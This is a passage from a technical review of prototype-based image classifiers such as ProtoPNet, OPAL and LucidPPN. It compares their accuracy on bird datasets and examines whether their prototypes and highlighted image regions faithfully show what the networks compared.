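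Schlinge and colleagues tested this pruning rule on the birds. It removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes, and accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. They infer that the removed prototypes still mattered to the classification, but the evidence is weak because the drop is no larger than the variation between their training runs. The remaining prototypes overlapped the background about as much as before. This result is firmer, and it suggests that the rule misses many of the prototypes it is meant to remove. Schlinge and colleagues also found that the five most active prototypes in an image tend to peak close together on the grid.

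Accuracy alone does not show whether a network's prototypes respond to relevant parts of an image. Lin and Wright trained ProtoPNet to detect manipulated faces in video frames. In the example they show, eight of ten prototypes responded to the background and two to the cheeks. ProtoPNet's accuracy was 93.24%, compared with 93.25% for their own design, whose prototypes covered six regions of the face.

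### Three remedies from 2026

Earlier designs shared, merged or pruned prototypes, or added penalties for similarity. Three designs from 2026 build the separation into the network.

The network in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, called AMP, requires a class's prototypes to be perpendicular to one another and to have length 1. If the prototypes are the columns of a matrix $U_c$, the requirement is

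$$U_c^{\top} U_c = I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrices that satisfy this equation form a surface known as the Stiefel manifold, and after each training step the algorithm moves the prototypes back onto it. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are always $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so no two prototypes of a class can coincide. The class total is

$$t_c = \sum_k \sigma_{c,k}\,\max_z\,(u_{c,k}^{\top} z)^2$$

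where $u_{c,k}$ is a prototype and $\sigma_{c,k}$ is a weight that is never negative. A penalty drives some of these weights to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding prototypes. The network starts with ten per class, and most bird images end up activating three.

Perpendicular prototypes can still respond to the same place in an image, because one latent patch may have large components in several directions. AMP therefore adds one penalty on diffuse activation maps and another on overlapping ones. With a ResNet-50 backbone, it reached 88.4% accuracy on the birds. Without the perpendicularity requirement, accuracy fell to 85.2%, and consistency, which measures how reliably a prototype lands on the same labelled body part across images, fell from 76.8 to 65.0. Removing the overlap penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points and consistency by 2.2. Fifty participants rated how the explanations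 looked and found AMP's more diverse and concise than ProtoPNet's, but this did not test whether the explanations helped.

*OPAL* goes further by fixing the prototypes instead of learning them. Each species gets five axes of a 1,000-dimensional space, and each prototype is the direction of one axis. Training changes only the backbone and a layer that maps its output to these coordinates. At every grid position, a softmax over all 1,000 coordinates makes the values add up to 1, so a position that strongly supports one prototype cannot strongly support another. The network takes each coordinate's maximum over the grid, scales the resulting vector to length 1, and picks the species whose reference vector, an equal mixture of its five axes, is nearest.

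The equal mixture favors spreading the evidence across a species' five coordinates. If the coordinates have a combined length $r$, their similarity to the reference vector is $r$ when all five are equal, but only $r/\sqrt{5}$ (about $0.45r$) when just one is nonzero. Training needs only the cross-entropy loss and runs in a single stage.

In an *OPAL* experiment, making prototypes perpendicular did little by itself to stop them from peaking at the same position. The paper's collapse score is 0 when a species' five prototypes all peak at different grid positions and 100 when they all peak at the same one. Without the softmax across coordinates, the average score on the birds was 77.3, so the five prototypes peaked at only about two different positions. With the softmax, it was 1.7, so at most one image in fifteen had any shared position. Prototypes at different positions may still show the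 same part, since neighbouring patches may both cover the head.

The consistency scores are hard to compare between papers. *OPAL* lists 50.5 for its own network and 28.3 for ProtoPNet on the birds, while *This Looks Distinctly Like That* gives ProtoPNet 56.0. Both papers show an improvement over ProtoPNet, but we can't tell from these scores which of the two new designs is better.

Lin and Wright's network, DAPL, uses attention. An attention head rewrites each latent patch as a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, and different heads can learn different mixtures. DAPL has ten heads and ten prototypes per species, and it compares each prototype only with the output of its own head, so the ten prototypes are in ten different latent spaces. One drawback is that a high score at one position is weaker evidence about that spot, because every position in a head's output can draw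 on the whole photograph.

Lin and Wright acknowledge in their appendix that the design doesn't guarantee variety, because several heads may learn the same conspicuous feature. They add a loss that pushes each prototype to match its own head better than the others, and optionally a loss that penalises activation outside the bird's outline. Their diversity measure runs from 0 to 1 and rises when prototypes overlap less and spread more evenly over the labelled parts. It rose from 0.152 for ProtoPNet to 0.277 with the attention heads, and to 0.427 with the outline loss. More than half of the gain therefore came from the outline loss, which requires an outline of the bird for every training image. Accuracy was highest, at 82.0%, when some background activation was allowed.

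AMP and OPAL gain variety in their prototypes by not tying each one exactly to a training example. After projection, AMP's prototypes would generally no longer be at right angles to each other, and OPAL's axes are not image patches. Both networks illustrate a prototype with training patches that activate it strongly, so the picture shows an example of what the prototype responds to, not the prototype itself. DAPL keeps projection but restricts it to patches that lie mostly on the bird.

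### Accuracy, in 2019 and now

Chen and colleagues presented ProtoPNet in 2019. On cropped bird photographs, it scored between 76.1% and 80.2%, depending on the backbone, and stayed within 3.5 points of plain networks. Three ProtoPNets combined reached 84.8%, close to the best bird classifiers of the time.

These figures are probably somewhat too high. Carmichael and colleagues found that the original code had no separate validation data and used accuracy on the test images to guide training, and that later implementations repeated the flaw. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that applies ProtoPNet to breast scans, points out that the original work chose and evaluated its best model on the same images. The figures are reproducible, though. For *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues retrained ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 backbone and got 79.6%,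 compared with the original 79.2%.

Schlinge and colleagues kept validation and test images separate and got 70.2% for ProtoPNet. They also changed the training schedule and expected this to lower the results, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the flaw.

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) leaves a trained backbone unchanged. It learns a set of reference vectors that summarise the backbone's latent patches, then fits a last layer without negative weights. The table compares results on the bird dataset, with a dash where a paper has no figure for the same backbone.

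| Source | Backbone | Plain network | ProtoPNet | Newer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | – |
| Chen and colleagues | DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | – |
| Schlinge and colleagues | ResNet-50 | – | 70.2% | PIP-Net, 74.0% |
| Janusz and colleagues | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% | – | ProtoQuant, 87.6% |
| *This Looks Distinctly Like That* | ResNet-50 | 85.1% | 84.0% | AMP, 88.4% |
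| *OPAL* | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2% | – | OPAL, 85.6% |
| Lin and Wright | DenseNet-161 | – | 76.1% | DAPL, 81.7% |

AMP and OPAL both beat their plain counterparts, but the result depends on which plain network is used. OPAL's plain ConvNeXt-Tiny scores 84.2%, whereas the same backbone reaches 88.4% in the comparison by Janusz and colleagues, 2.8 points above OPAL. The gap between the plain networks is larger for ResNet-50. OPAL improves by 8.2 points on a plain ResNet-50 that scores 72.6%, while Janusz and colleagues list one at 84.5%. AMP's ResNet-50 was previously trained on nature photographs, which helps with birds. A specialised classifier without prototypes scored 89.2% in the same comparison.

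DAPL's gain of more than five points over ProtoPNet also depends on which ProtoPNet result is used as the baseline. The baseline of 76.1% is close to the 75.7% that Chen and colleagues reported for this backbone on uncropped photographs, and well below the 80.1% they reported on cropped ones.

Results on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals, also suggest that using prototypes reduces accuracy only slightly. ProtoQuant scored 82.9% with a large backbone, compared with 84.1% for the plain network, and OPAL scored 76.1%, compared with 76.7%. The best prototype-based networks now seem to come within one or two percentage points of a well-trained plain network. The evidence that prototypes improve accuracy is much weaker.

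Shortening a network's explanations may also reduce its accuracy unless the network is trained further. In one experiment, ProtoQuant reached 87.8% on the birds with its full set of reference vectors. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten highest-weighted vectors per species, accuracy fell to 67.2%. Further training to adapt the network to the smaller set brought accuracy back up to 86.1%.

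### Different runs find different prototypes

Training starts from random values and uses the images in random order, and the loss has no single best set of prototypes. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) starts from the observation that a task tends to have many different, equally good models, which may disagree about individual cases. Donnelly, Guo and colleagues therefore search for many near-optimal ProtoPNets for the same task, instead of accepting the one that training produces.

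A prototype therefore shows how one trained network recognises a species. Another network may be just as accurate but rely on the bird's wing instead of its head. Fixing the prototypes in advance, as OPAL does, probably doesn't remove this variation. For example, the third axis assigned to the clay-coloured sparrow is the same in every run, but the backbone still has to learn which part of the bird activates it.

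## Why can a person not read a latent prototype directly?

After training, a ProtoPNet prototype is a copy of one latent patch, which is a list of a few hundred numbers. A person cannot read these numbers the way a doctor reads blood-test results, because they have no names or units. The way the network uses the numbers does not help anyone name them either.

### Rotating the latent space

Suppose someone rotates the whole latent space, turning every latent patch and every prototype around the origin in the same way. A matrix $Q$ with $Q^{\top}Q = I$ describes such a rotation, so the distance between a patch $z$ and a prototype $p$ becomes

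$$\lVert Qz - Qp \rVert^2 = (z-p)^{\top} Q^{\top} Q\,(z-p) = \lVert z - p \rVert^2$$

Every distance stays the same, and so does everything ProtoPNet calculates from distances: the similarity scores, the activation maps, the class totals and the predictions. Projection would also pick the same training patches.

Rotating the latent space changes the individual numbers. For example, a patch at (0.7, 0.4) and a prototype at (0.5, 0.4) differ by 0.2 in the first coordinate and agree in the second. After a 45-degree rotation, they differ by about 0.14 in both. Anyone who had attributed the mismatch to "feature 1" would now have to attribute it equally to two features, although the network behaves exactly as before. The argument also applies to the cosine similarity that Li and colleagues describe, because a rotation preserves the angle between two vectors.

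This argument applies only to the prototype layer and the layers after it. Inside the backbone, functions such as the sigmoid act on one coordinate at a time, so some coordinates may correspond to something recognisable. A rotation can also push values outside the range from 0 to 1, so the rotated network would need an extra layer after the sigmoid and would not strictly be a ProtoPNet.

A narrower version of the argument needs no extra layer. Reversing the signs of the weights and the constant that feed a coordinate makes the sigmoid output $1 - x$ instead of $x$. Making the same change to that coordinate in every prototype leaves all distances unchanged. So a value of 0.9 in the seventeenth coordinate has no more meaning on its own than 0.1.

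The argument does not apply to designs that give each prototype its own channel, meaning its own coordinate in the final grid. In *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024), a channel holds the score of one body part of one species, so a rotation would mix the scores of different prototypes and change the predictions. For the same reason, the argument does not apply to OPAL, whose prototypes are the axes of its latent space.

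In such a network, a single number does have a fixed role. But someone who knows that a channel is assigned to the head of a lazuli bunting, a small North American songbird, doesn't yet know which heads activate it. LucidPPN calculates each channel from a weighted sum of unnamed backbone features, and rotating those features and their weights together would leave the sum unchanged. People still have to look at pictures to find out what the channel responds to.

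### What a person sees instead

Since nobody can read the vector, the explanation shows pictures, and this involves three substitutions:

- A training example stands for a vector. The user sees the head of a clay-coloured sparrow in place of a list of numbers. The vector may depend mostly on one property of that head, such as its stripes, and the picture does not show which.
- A pixel region stands for a latent patch. The explanation draws a rectangle on the photograph, although pixels outside the rectangle may have influenced the vector.
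- Visual likeness stands for a small distance. The user judges a match by how alike two crops look, while the network measures how far apart two vectors are. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* warns that inputs with similar latent representations need not share any features a person would recognise, and supports this with tests that use added noise and image compression.

Each substitution can fail while the other two hold. A rectangle can enclose the right pixels, and the two crops can look alike to everyone, but a user may still not know whether the colour or the stripes produced the score. Or a user might know that a prototype concerns the colour of the throat but see a rectangle around the tail.

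For some networks, there isn't even a picture of each prototype. Elhadri and colleagues mention MMPNet, whose prototypes each combine several kinds of data over time and can't be turned back into a form that people can interpret.

### One crop, many possible meanings

In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) use a white pelican to show that an image crop can leave unclear which feature a prototype represents. The crop shows the bird's neck and beak, and the network gives a high score to a similar crop from another photograph. The prototype might represent a white neck, an orange beak or the shape of the beak.

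A person can't read a latent prototype from its image crop, even though the vector and the crop correspond exactly after projection. The prototype's role in the network depends on which image regions lie close to it in latent space, and the crop is only one of them. For example, a crop of a pelican with a long orange beak and a white neck belongs to three different groups of image regions, those showing white necks, orange beaks and long beaks. To tell which group the prototype matches, a viewer would have to know which changes to the crop would lower the similarity score, and one unchanged picture can't show that.

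People tend to assume that a network judges similarity as they do. Nauta and colleagues cite research showing that people judge it mainly by shape. Studies of image networks have found that some rely strongly on texture, and others on colour or shape. A viewer who assumes that the network also relies mainly on shape may therefore be wrong, and nothing in the picture would reveal the mistake.

People's expectations about the task can also mislead them. Elhadri and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, using the example of a ProtoPNet with prototypes for neighbourhoods with lower and higher house prices. Each patch is large and covers several elements of the scene, so viewers can assume the prototype represents whichever element they already associate with expensive houses.

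The problem occurs in tables as well as images. Every feature in a table has a name, but a user still can't tell which features made a case resemble its prototype. *This part looks alike this* (2025) proposes highlighting the features that were important for both the case and the prototype.

### Altering one property at a time

Nauta and colleagues try to find out which property counted by changing the photograph. They make five altered copies of each image and compare the similarity scores before and after:

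- For contrast, they average every pixel with the image's mean grey value.
- For saturation, they average the image with its own greyscale version.
- For hue, they shift every pixel's position on the colour wheel.
- For shape, they warp the image by moving pixels along a sine wave in both directions.
- For texture, they apply a noise-removal filter that blurs fine patterns and largely preserves outlines.

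The local importance of a property is the drop in the similarity score, $g - \hat g$, where $g$ is the score for the original image and $\hat g$ the score for the altered one. Both scores are taken at the same grid position. Suppose a photograph of a blue bird scores 4.0 against a prototype, 3.9 after the hue shift and 2.5 after the warp. Hue then has an importance of 0.1 and shape an importance of 1.5, which suggests that a purple bird of the same shape would also match the prototype.

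To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average the local importance over all training images, weighting each image by its original score:

$$\phi_{\text{global}} = \frac{\sum_k g_k\,(g_k - \hat g_k)}{\sum_k g_k}$$

The weights matter because most photographs don't contain the part in question. If a second photograph scores only 0.2 and the warp doesn't change that score, the plain average for shape falls to 0.75, while the weighted average is still about 1.43.

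Nauta and colleagues applied the method to a ProtoPNet with an accuracy of 77.4%. In many cases the result agreed with what a person would guess from the crop. The clearest exception is a prototype from the spotted catbird, a green bird with pale spots. Texture, contrast and saturation mattered for this prototype but hue was unimportant, although a person would probably look for something green. The test photographs of other species that scored highest against it showed dotted patterns that stood out from their background, and the birds were not generally green.

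That check is persuasive because it doesn't depend on the altered images, but it covers only one prototype, which Nauta and colleagues chose as an illustration. They also checked all the prototypes. Among the 9,000 pairs from the same species, 194 were less than 0.15 apart in latent space but not identical. They treated each prototype's five importance scores as a vector and found an average distance of 0.013 for these close pairs, compared with 0.119 for all pairs. They take this as a sign that the explanations are consistent. However, two prototypes that are close together are at nearly the same distance from any patch, original or altered, so their importance scores could hardly differ much. The result is therefore little evidence that "hue" and "shape" are the right names for what the prototypes respond to.

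The method has several other limits, only some of which Nauta and colleagues discuss:

- The properties overlap. Removing fine texture can also soften an outline, and the importance scores treat the two as separate.
- Nobody knows the right answer for a real prototype, so there is no way to measure how often the method is wrong.
- The alterations affect the whole photograph. Since a latent patch draws on a large part of the image, a drop in the score may come from changes outside the crop.
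- A strongly warped bird is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the backbone handles unfamiliar images poorly, even if the prototype doesn't depend on shape.
- If either the colour or the shape is enough for a good match, changing one at a time will make both seem unimportant.

The similarity function is very steep near zero distance, so an alteration can also seem far more important for a near-perfect match than for a moderate one, even if it increases both squared distances by the same amount. It is therefore safer to compare the five properties for one prototype and one image than to compare importance scores across prototypes.

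*This Looks Like Those* argues that even when a result correctly shows that texture is important, the user still doesn't know what kind of texture. A user who knows that texture matters can easily name the catbird's dots, but many patches contain several patterns.

### Showing several examples

*This Looks Like Those* presents a different remedy, ProtoConcepts, which illustrates each prototype with several training patches. Each prototype is one of the balls in latent space described earlier. Because no single patch is the prototype, ProtoConcepts skips projection and can show any training patch inside the ball.

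The balls have to contain enough patches without becoming too large. ProtoPNet's cluster cost pulls each training image towards only the nearest prototype of the correct species, while ProtoConcepts pulls it towards several, up to ten in some versions. A penalty on the squared radius keeps the balls small. After training, the network discards any ball that contains no training patch, because there would be no patch to show as an example of that prototype.

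The starting radius affects how many prototypes remain and how accurate the model is. In a version with 202 shared prototypes, a radius of 4.0 left only 61 balls with patches in them, and accuracy on the birds fell from 85.4% to 81.5% after the empty balls were removed. With a radius of 4.5, 188 prototypes remained and accuracy was 85.2%. A larger radius fills all the balls, but they may contain patches that have little in common.

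Comparing several patches can reveal which features a prototype does not require, which a single patch cannot do. Every patch in the ball gets the same score, so a difference between two of them cannot have affected that score. If one shows a red throat and another a grey throat, a red throat is not necessary. The paper's example is the male ruby-throated hummingbird. ProtoPNet's explanation shows a red throat, which is also how birdwatchers tell the male from the female. The ProtoConcepts patches suggest that its own prototype also covers the grey head and the change of colour towards the body, with either red or grey on the throat. The two networks were separate, so this doesn't prove that ProtoPNet's prototype ignores the red, but it shows how easily a single crop could make an unnecessary feature look necessary.

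A viewer can rule out properties more easily than identify the one that matters, because the patches may have many things in common. Ten crops from one species tend to share colour, markings, shape and often the type of background. Varied patches are more informative, and networks that share prototypes between species are better at providing them. For a Baltimore oriole, one shared prototype includes patches from orchard orioles and eastern towhees. These birds share a black head and a slender beak, but a viewer still can't tell whether the head, the beak or the combination mattered.

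The ProtoConcepts paper also reports a user study. Participants saw the explanations for a network's two most probable species, without the probabilities, and had to choose the one it had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that more patches help with this task, but weaker evidence that people understood the prototypes, because they could choose correctly by overall resemblance without knowing which property the network had used.

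*PIP-Net* (2023) reports prototypes that correlate with labelled object parts, and concludes that the network closes the "semantic gap" between latent space and pixels. Elhadri and colleagues accept that the prototypes fit human intuition, but point out that PIP-Net doesn't state what they mean. If ten patches for a prototype all show a beak, the viewer knows roughly where the relevant feature is, but still has to decide whether it is the beak's colour or its shape.

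### Separating colour from shape

LucidPPN addresses that choice by changing the network's input. One branch receives a greyscale version of the photograph and scores shape and texture. The other receives the photograph shrunk to the size of the latent grid and scores the colour at each position separately, so it cannot use shape. The network multiplies the two scores at every position, takes the maximum over the grid, and averages the results for all the parts of a species.

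For one photograph of a lazuli bunting, the explanation lists these scores for four body parts:

| Part shown | Shape and texture | Colour | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Next row | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Next row | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Bottom row | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The average is 0.86. A user can see that the part in the bottom row matched slightly worse in shape or texture than in colour, which a single score of 0.72 would not have shown. Each prototype also comes with five grey patches, a bar of typical colours and five colour patches. During training, a separate network, PDiscoNet, outlines the body parts so that each prototype covers the same part in every species and users can compare head with head.

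Pach and colleagues tested how much the networks depend on colour by randomly shifting the hues of the bird photographs while preserving their brightness. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%, and LucidPPN's from 81.9% to 71.7%. PIP-Net's ordinary explanations would not have revealed how heavily it relied on colour. LucidPPN's grey branch alone stayed at 80.3% because its input hardly changes. Adding the colour branch raises accuracy by less than two points on normal photographs but lowers it by 8.6 points on the shifted ones. The network multiplies the two branches' scores, so a poor colour match can cancel a good match in shape.

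Their first user study used the same task as the ProtoConcepts test. The 30 people with LucidPPN's explanations chose correctly 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the 30 people with PIP-Net's. For the published version of *LucidPPN*, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2025) added a group that used a network with the same part outlines but only one branch, which received colour images. This group did about as well as the LucidPPN group. Pach and colleagues therefore attribute most of the benefit to the consistent body parts, and separating colour seems to have contributed little. The one-branch network was also more accurate on the birds, at 86.6% to LucidPPN's 81.5%.

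In another of their experiments, forty participants rated from 1 to 5 how much colour had influenced a prediction. Those who saw the grey patches and colour bars without the scores did no better than chance, while those who also saw the scores did 23% better. Displaying colour separately did not convey its influence without the two scores.

LucidPPN leaves shape and texture mixed, as Pach and colleagues acknowledge, so the viewer still has to guess whether a grey patch of wing matched because of its outline or its bars. It also separates colour incompletely. A greyscale image still shows the difference between a black head and a white one, which most people would call a difference in colour, and the colour branch receives that information too.

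Describing each prototype in words would remove some of this guesswork, and both *This Looks Like Those* and *LucidPPN* suggest it for future work. It would help most where the features already have names, as with birds. *This Looks Like Those* points out that in a mammogram, the network may compare a type of breast tissue that is hard to describe and has no name.

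## Does the highlighted region show what the network compared?

Asking whether a crop matched by its colour or its shape assumes that the crop shows the part of the photograph the network compared. ProtoPNet's method of drawing crops doesn't ensure this.

### How ProtoPNet draws a box

A prototype's activation map consists of the 49 similarities on the 7 by 7 grid. ProtoPNet enlarges this map to the size of the photograph by bicubic interpolation, which fits a smooth surface through the 49 values and reads off one value for each of the 50,176 pixels. The explanation overlays the enlarged map on the photograph as a heat map. ProtoPNet then draws the smallest rectangle that encloses all pixels with values above the 95th percentile. The same procedure produces the crop of the training photograph that illustrates the prototype.

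The rule always keeps 5% of the pixels, about 2,500, however strong the match is. If they form one compact patch, the box is roughly 50 pixels on a side. If two distant grid positions have nearly equal similarities, the box may have to enclose both and can span most of the bird. Carmichael and colleagues also object to the heat map's smoothness, because it leads non-experts to believe the method has estimated the importance of individual pixels.

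Many later networks use the same procedure. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) lists four successors that share ProtoPNet's code, including ProtoPool and TesNet, and Schlinge and colleagues add PIP-Net. ProtoTree changes one step by setting every grid position except the best one to zero before enlarging the map.

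### Why the box can be in the wrong place

Enlarging the map assumes that the top right cell of the grid describes the top right of the photograph. The network's predictions don't depend on this correspondence. Carmichael and colleagues mention the example of adding a step to the end of the backbone that swaps the grid's rows and columns. Every similarity score would stay the same, because each is the maximum over all positions, but a box in the top right corner would move to the bottom left.

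In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) use a tiny network to prove that ordinary convolutional layers can cause the same problem. The input is a 3 by 3 image of 0s with a 1 in the top left pixel. Each of the two layers has a filter that copies the value from one step up and one step left, so the first layer moves the 1 to the centre. The second layer applies the same filter at only every other position, which leaves a 2 by 2 grid with the 1 in its bottom right cell. Enlarging this grid highlights the bottom right of the image, although only the top left pixel had any effect.

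This proves that a grid position needn't match the same position in the picture, but the filters are artificial, and a trained backbone may keep the two roughly aligned. A more common problem is that the receptive field usually covers the whole image, so pixels outside the box can also influence the score. Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that ProtoPNet's code computes the receptive field but never uses it.

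A receptive field only shows which pixels can affect the score, and most of them may affect it very little. Finding out which ones matter requires either tracing the computation back to the pixels or altering the pixels and measuring how the score changes.

### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, present prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which traces the computation backwards. It treats the similarity score as an amount of "relevance" and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn:

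1. The grid position with the highest similarity receives the whole score. The other positions receive nothing, because the maximum ignored them.
2. PRP divides this amount among the coordinates of the winning latent patch $z$. The share of coordinate $c$ is proportional to $1/\big((z_c - p_c)^2 + \epsilon\big)$, where $p$ is the prototype, so the coordinates that match most closely receive the most.
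3. In each layer of the backbone, PRP passes a unit's relevance back to the units that fed it, in proportion to their positive contributions. Units that lowered its value receive nothing.
4. At the first layer, a similar rule, which takes account of the lowest and highest possible pixel values, distributes the relevance over the pixels.

For example, suppose the score is 4 and a latent patch has only three coordinates, whose squared differences from the prototype are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. With $\epsilon$ at 0.0001, the coordinates receive relevances of about 3.57, 0.39 and 0.04. If a unit in an earlier layer has a relevance of 2 and its inputs contributed +3, +1 and −2 to its value, those inputs receive 1.5, 0.5 and 0.

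PRP uses the network's actual weights, which the enlarged map ignores, but its rules for dividing relevance are still choices. The second step depends on which coordinates of latent space match closely, so rotating that space can change the PRP map even though every similarity score stays the same. Wolf and colleagues make the related criticism that the family of methods PRP belongs to can give different maps to two networks with identical outputs.

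Gautam and colleagues tested both kinds of map on a ProtoPNet with a known fault. They added a yellow square, resembling a sticky note, to every stop sign in the training images. The network then recognised all the test stop signs with the square but only 6.5% of those without it, so it had clearly learned to rely on the square. Yet none of the enlarged maps for the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly focused on the square, though two seemed to cover part of it.

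Removing those two prototypes lowered accuracy on the marked signs to 21.6%, which seemed to confirm that they were the ones responding to the square. But accuracy rose again to 88.8% after Gautam and colleagues retrained only the last layer, so the eight remaining prototypes must also have contained information about the square. In a second network, trained with the square on half of the stop signs, the PRP maps showed relevance on the square for all ten prototypes, though less for three of them. The enlarged maps highlighted wider areas next to the square.

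### Deleting the pixels that a map marks as important

Xu-Darme and colleagues compared enlarged maps with PRP and SmoothGrads, which measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and averages the result over ten noisy copies of the image. They blacked out the most important pixels in each map, in steps of 0.1% up to 2% of the image. After each step, they measured how much of the similarity score remained at the original grid position, and they averaged the results. If a map correctly identifies the pixels that matter, little of the score should remain.

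The table gives the average fraction remaining for test images, with a ResNet-50 backbone. The last column is for maps that rank pixels at random.

| Network and images | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

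For ProtoPNet on birds, the enlarged map is much better than a random one and not far behind PRP. Position in the grid therefore gives some information about position in the picture, despite the counterexample. Cropping the photographs probably helps, as Xu-Darme and colleagues note, because the bird fills more of the image and a box is less likely to miss it. For ProtoTree, whose bird photographs were not cropped, the enlarged map is barely better than chance.

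They also checked how often the highlighted region appeared to miss the bird, counting a crop as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird's outline. With enlarged maps, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of its test patches were background, compared with 8.7% and 14.5% with SmoothGrads and 0.5% for both with PRP. A user who looked at the enlarged maps would conclude that ProtoTree often compares branches and sky, when most of those comparisons involve the bird.

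A method that always highlighted the bird would also get a low background figure, whatever the network had used. The conclusion therefore relies on the deletion test, which supports PRP for ProtoTree. In test images, deleting the pixels PRP highlighted lowered the score by an average of 35%, compared with 5% for the pixels highlighted by the enlarged map. But the drawing method doesn't explain every background prototype. For a ProtoPNet with a VGG19 backbone, 15.4% of the prototypes were background with enlarged maps, and 10.0% still were with PRP.

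Enlarged maps can thus make a sound network look biased, as with ProtoTree, or hide a real fault, as with the stop signs. Schlinge and colleagues chose PRP for their comparison of prototype networks partly because of these results.

When Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted progressively more pixels using PRP, ProtoPNet's prototypes lost 80% of their similarity score before 2% of the image was gone, while ProtoTree's took until around 7%. They treat the percentage deleted as a rough measure of the area that matters, and suggest that ProtoTree's area is larger because its prototypes serve all classes. But the two networks also use different similarity functions. If the squared distance rises from 0 to 0.19, ProtoPNet's logarithmic score falls by 80%, while ProtoTree's score, $e^{-d^2}$, falls by only 17%. Some of the difference in the deletion results may therefore come from the similarity functions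 rather than the size of the area.

### Changing everything outside the box

Users tend to assume that only the pixels inside the box affected the score. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, test this by altering only the pixels outside it. For each bird photograph, they take the prototype with the highest score and draw its box, using the 90th percentile instead of the 95th. An algorithm then makes 40 small changes to the pixels outside the box, each chosen to lower that prototype's score as much as possible.

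If the box contained everything the prototype responds to, the change would have no effect. The table shows the average results for four networks. "Box moved" is 0% if the boxes before and after the change coincide and 100% if they don't overlap at all.

| Network | Box moved | Fall in prototype's score | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
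| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

In ProtoPNet, an average of 13.5 additional prototypes from other species ranked above the attacked prototype after the attack. TesNet was the most robust overall. Sacha and colleagues suspect the reason is its similarity function, which projects each latent patch onto the prototype instead of measuring the distance between them. TesNet's special training losses don't seem to be the reason, since it did about as well without them.

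These numbers are a worst case, because the algorithm searches for the most damaging changes, and no ordinary change of background would resemble them. The test shows that pixels outside the box can affect the score, but not how much they did in the unaltered photograph. ProtoPNet's prototypes still kept about three quarters of their score, so the box is usually at least partly relevant.

Sacha and colleagues reduce the problem by changing the training. In one variant, the network processes each image twice, the second time with everything outside the box masked, and a loss penalises differences between the two activation maps. Another variant covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. For ProtoPNet, combining the two reduced the fall in score from 23.7% to 1.7% without lowering accuracy on normal images, but the extra pass adds about 40% to training time. Random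 masking alone seems the better choice, because it adds almost no training time and still reduced the fall to 5.0%, while raising accuracy on normal images to 78.6%.

This reduces the influence of pixels outside the highlighted region but doesn't rule it out. A firmer guarantee requires a different backbone or a different way of drawing the explanation.

### Limiting what a latent patch can see

Carmichael and colleagues restrict the receptive field in their network, PixPNet, by taking latent patches from an earlier layer of the backbone, before each patch has gathered information from most of the image. An algorithm computes exactly which pixels can influence each patch, and the explanation shows that region instead of a box from an enlarged map. In the heat map, each pixel gets the highest similarity of any patch whose receptive field includes it. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks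 with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) also uses receptive fields to show prototypes.

Pixels outside the region now cannot have affected that similarity. The cost is accuracy, because a patch that sees less has less information for telling species apart. These are the results for three backbones on uncropped bird photographs, each cut off at its fourth or fifth pooling layer:

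| Backbone | Average receptive field, earlier cut | Accuracy | Average receptive field, later cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 9.7% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| VGG16 | 15.7% | 76.4% | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG19 | 22.8% | 77.1% | 70.4% | 80.1% |

The earlier cut lowers accuracy by about three percentage points. PixPNet's best result, 81.8%, comes from a backbone whose receptive field is the whole image, so it is not evidence that local patches are enough. Even a receptive field of 9.7% covers about the area of a 70-by-70-pixel square, which could contain a bird's head but would not show which pixels of the head mattered.

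Carmichael and colleagues test their maps by starting from an image of random noise and restoring the original pixels, most important first. With VGG13 at the earlier cut, the prototype's score recovered after 13.0% of the pixels were restored in the order given by their map, compared with 84.1% for the enlarged map. This test favors their method, because restoring a patch's whole receptive field has to restore the patch's similarity to the prototype.

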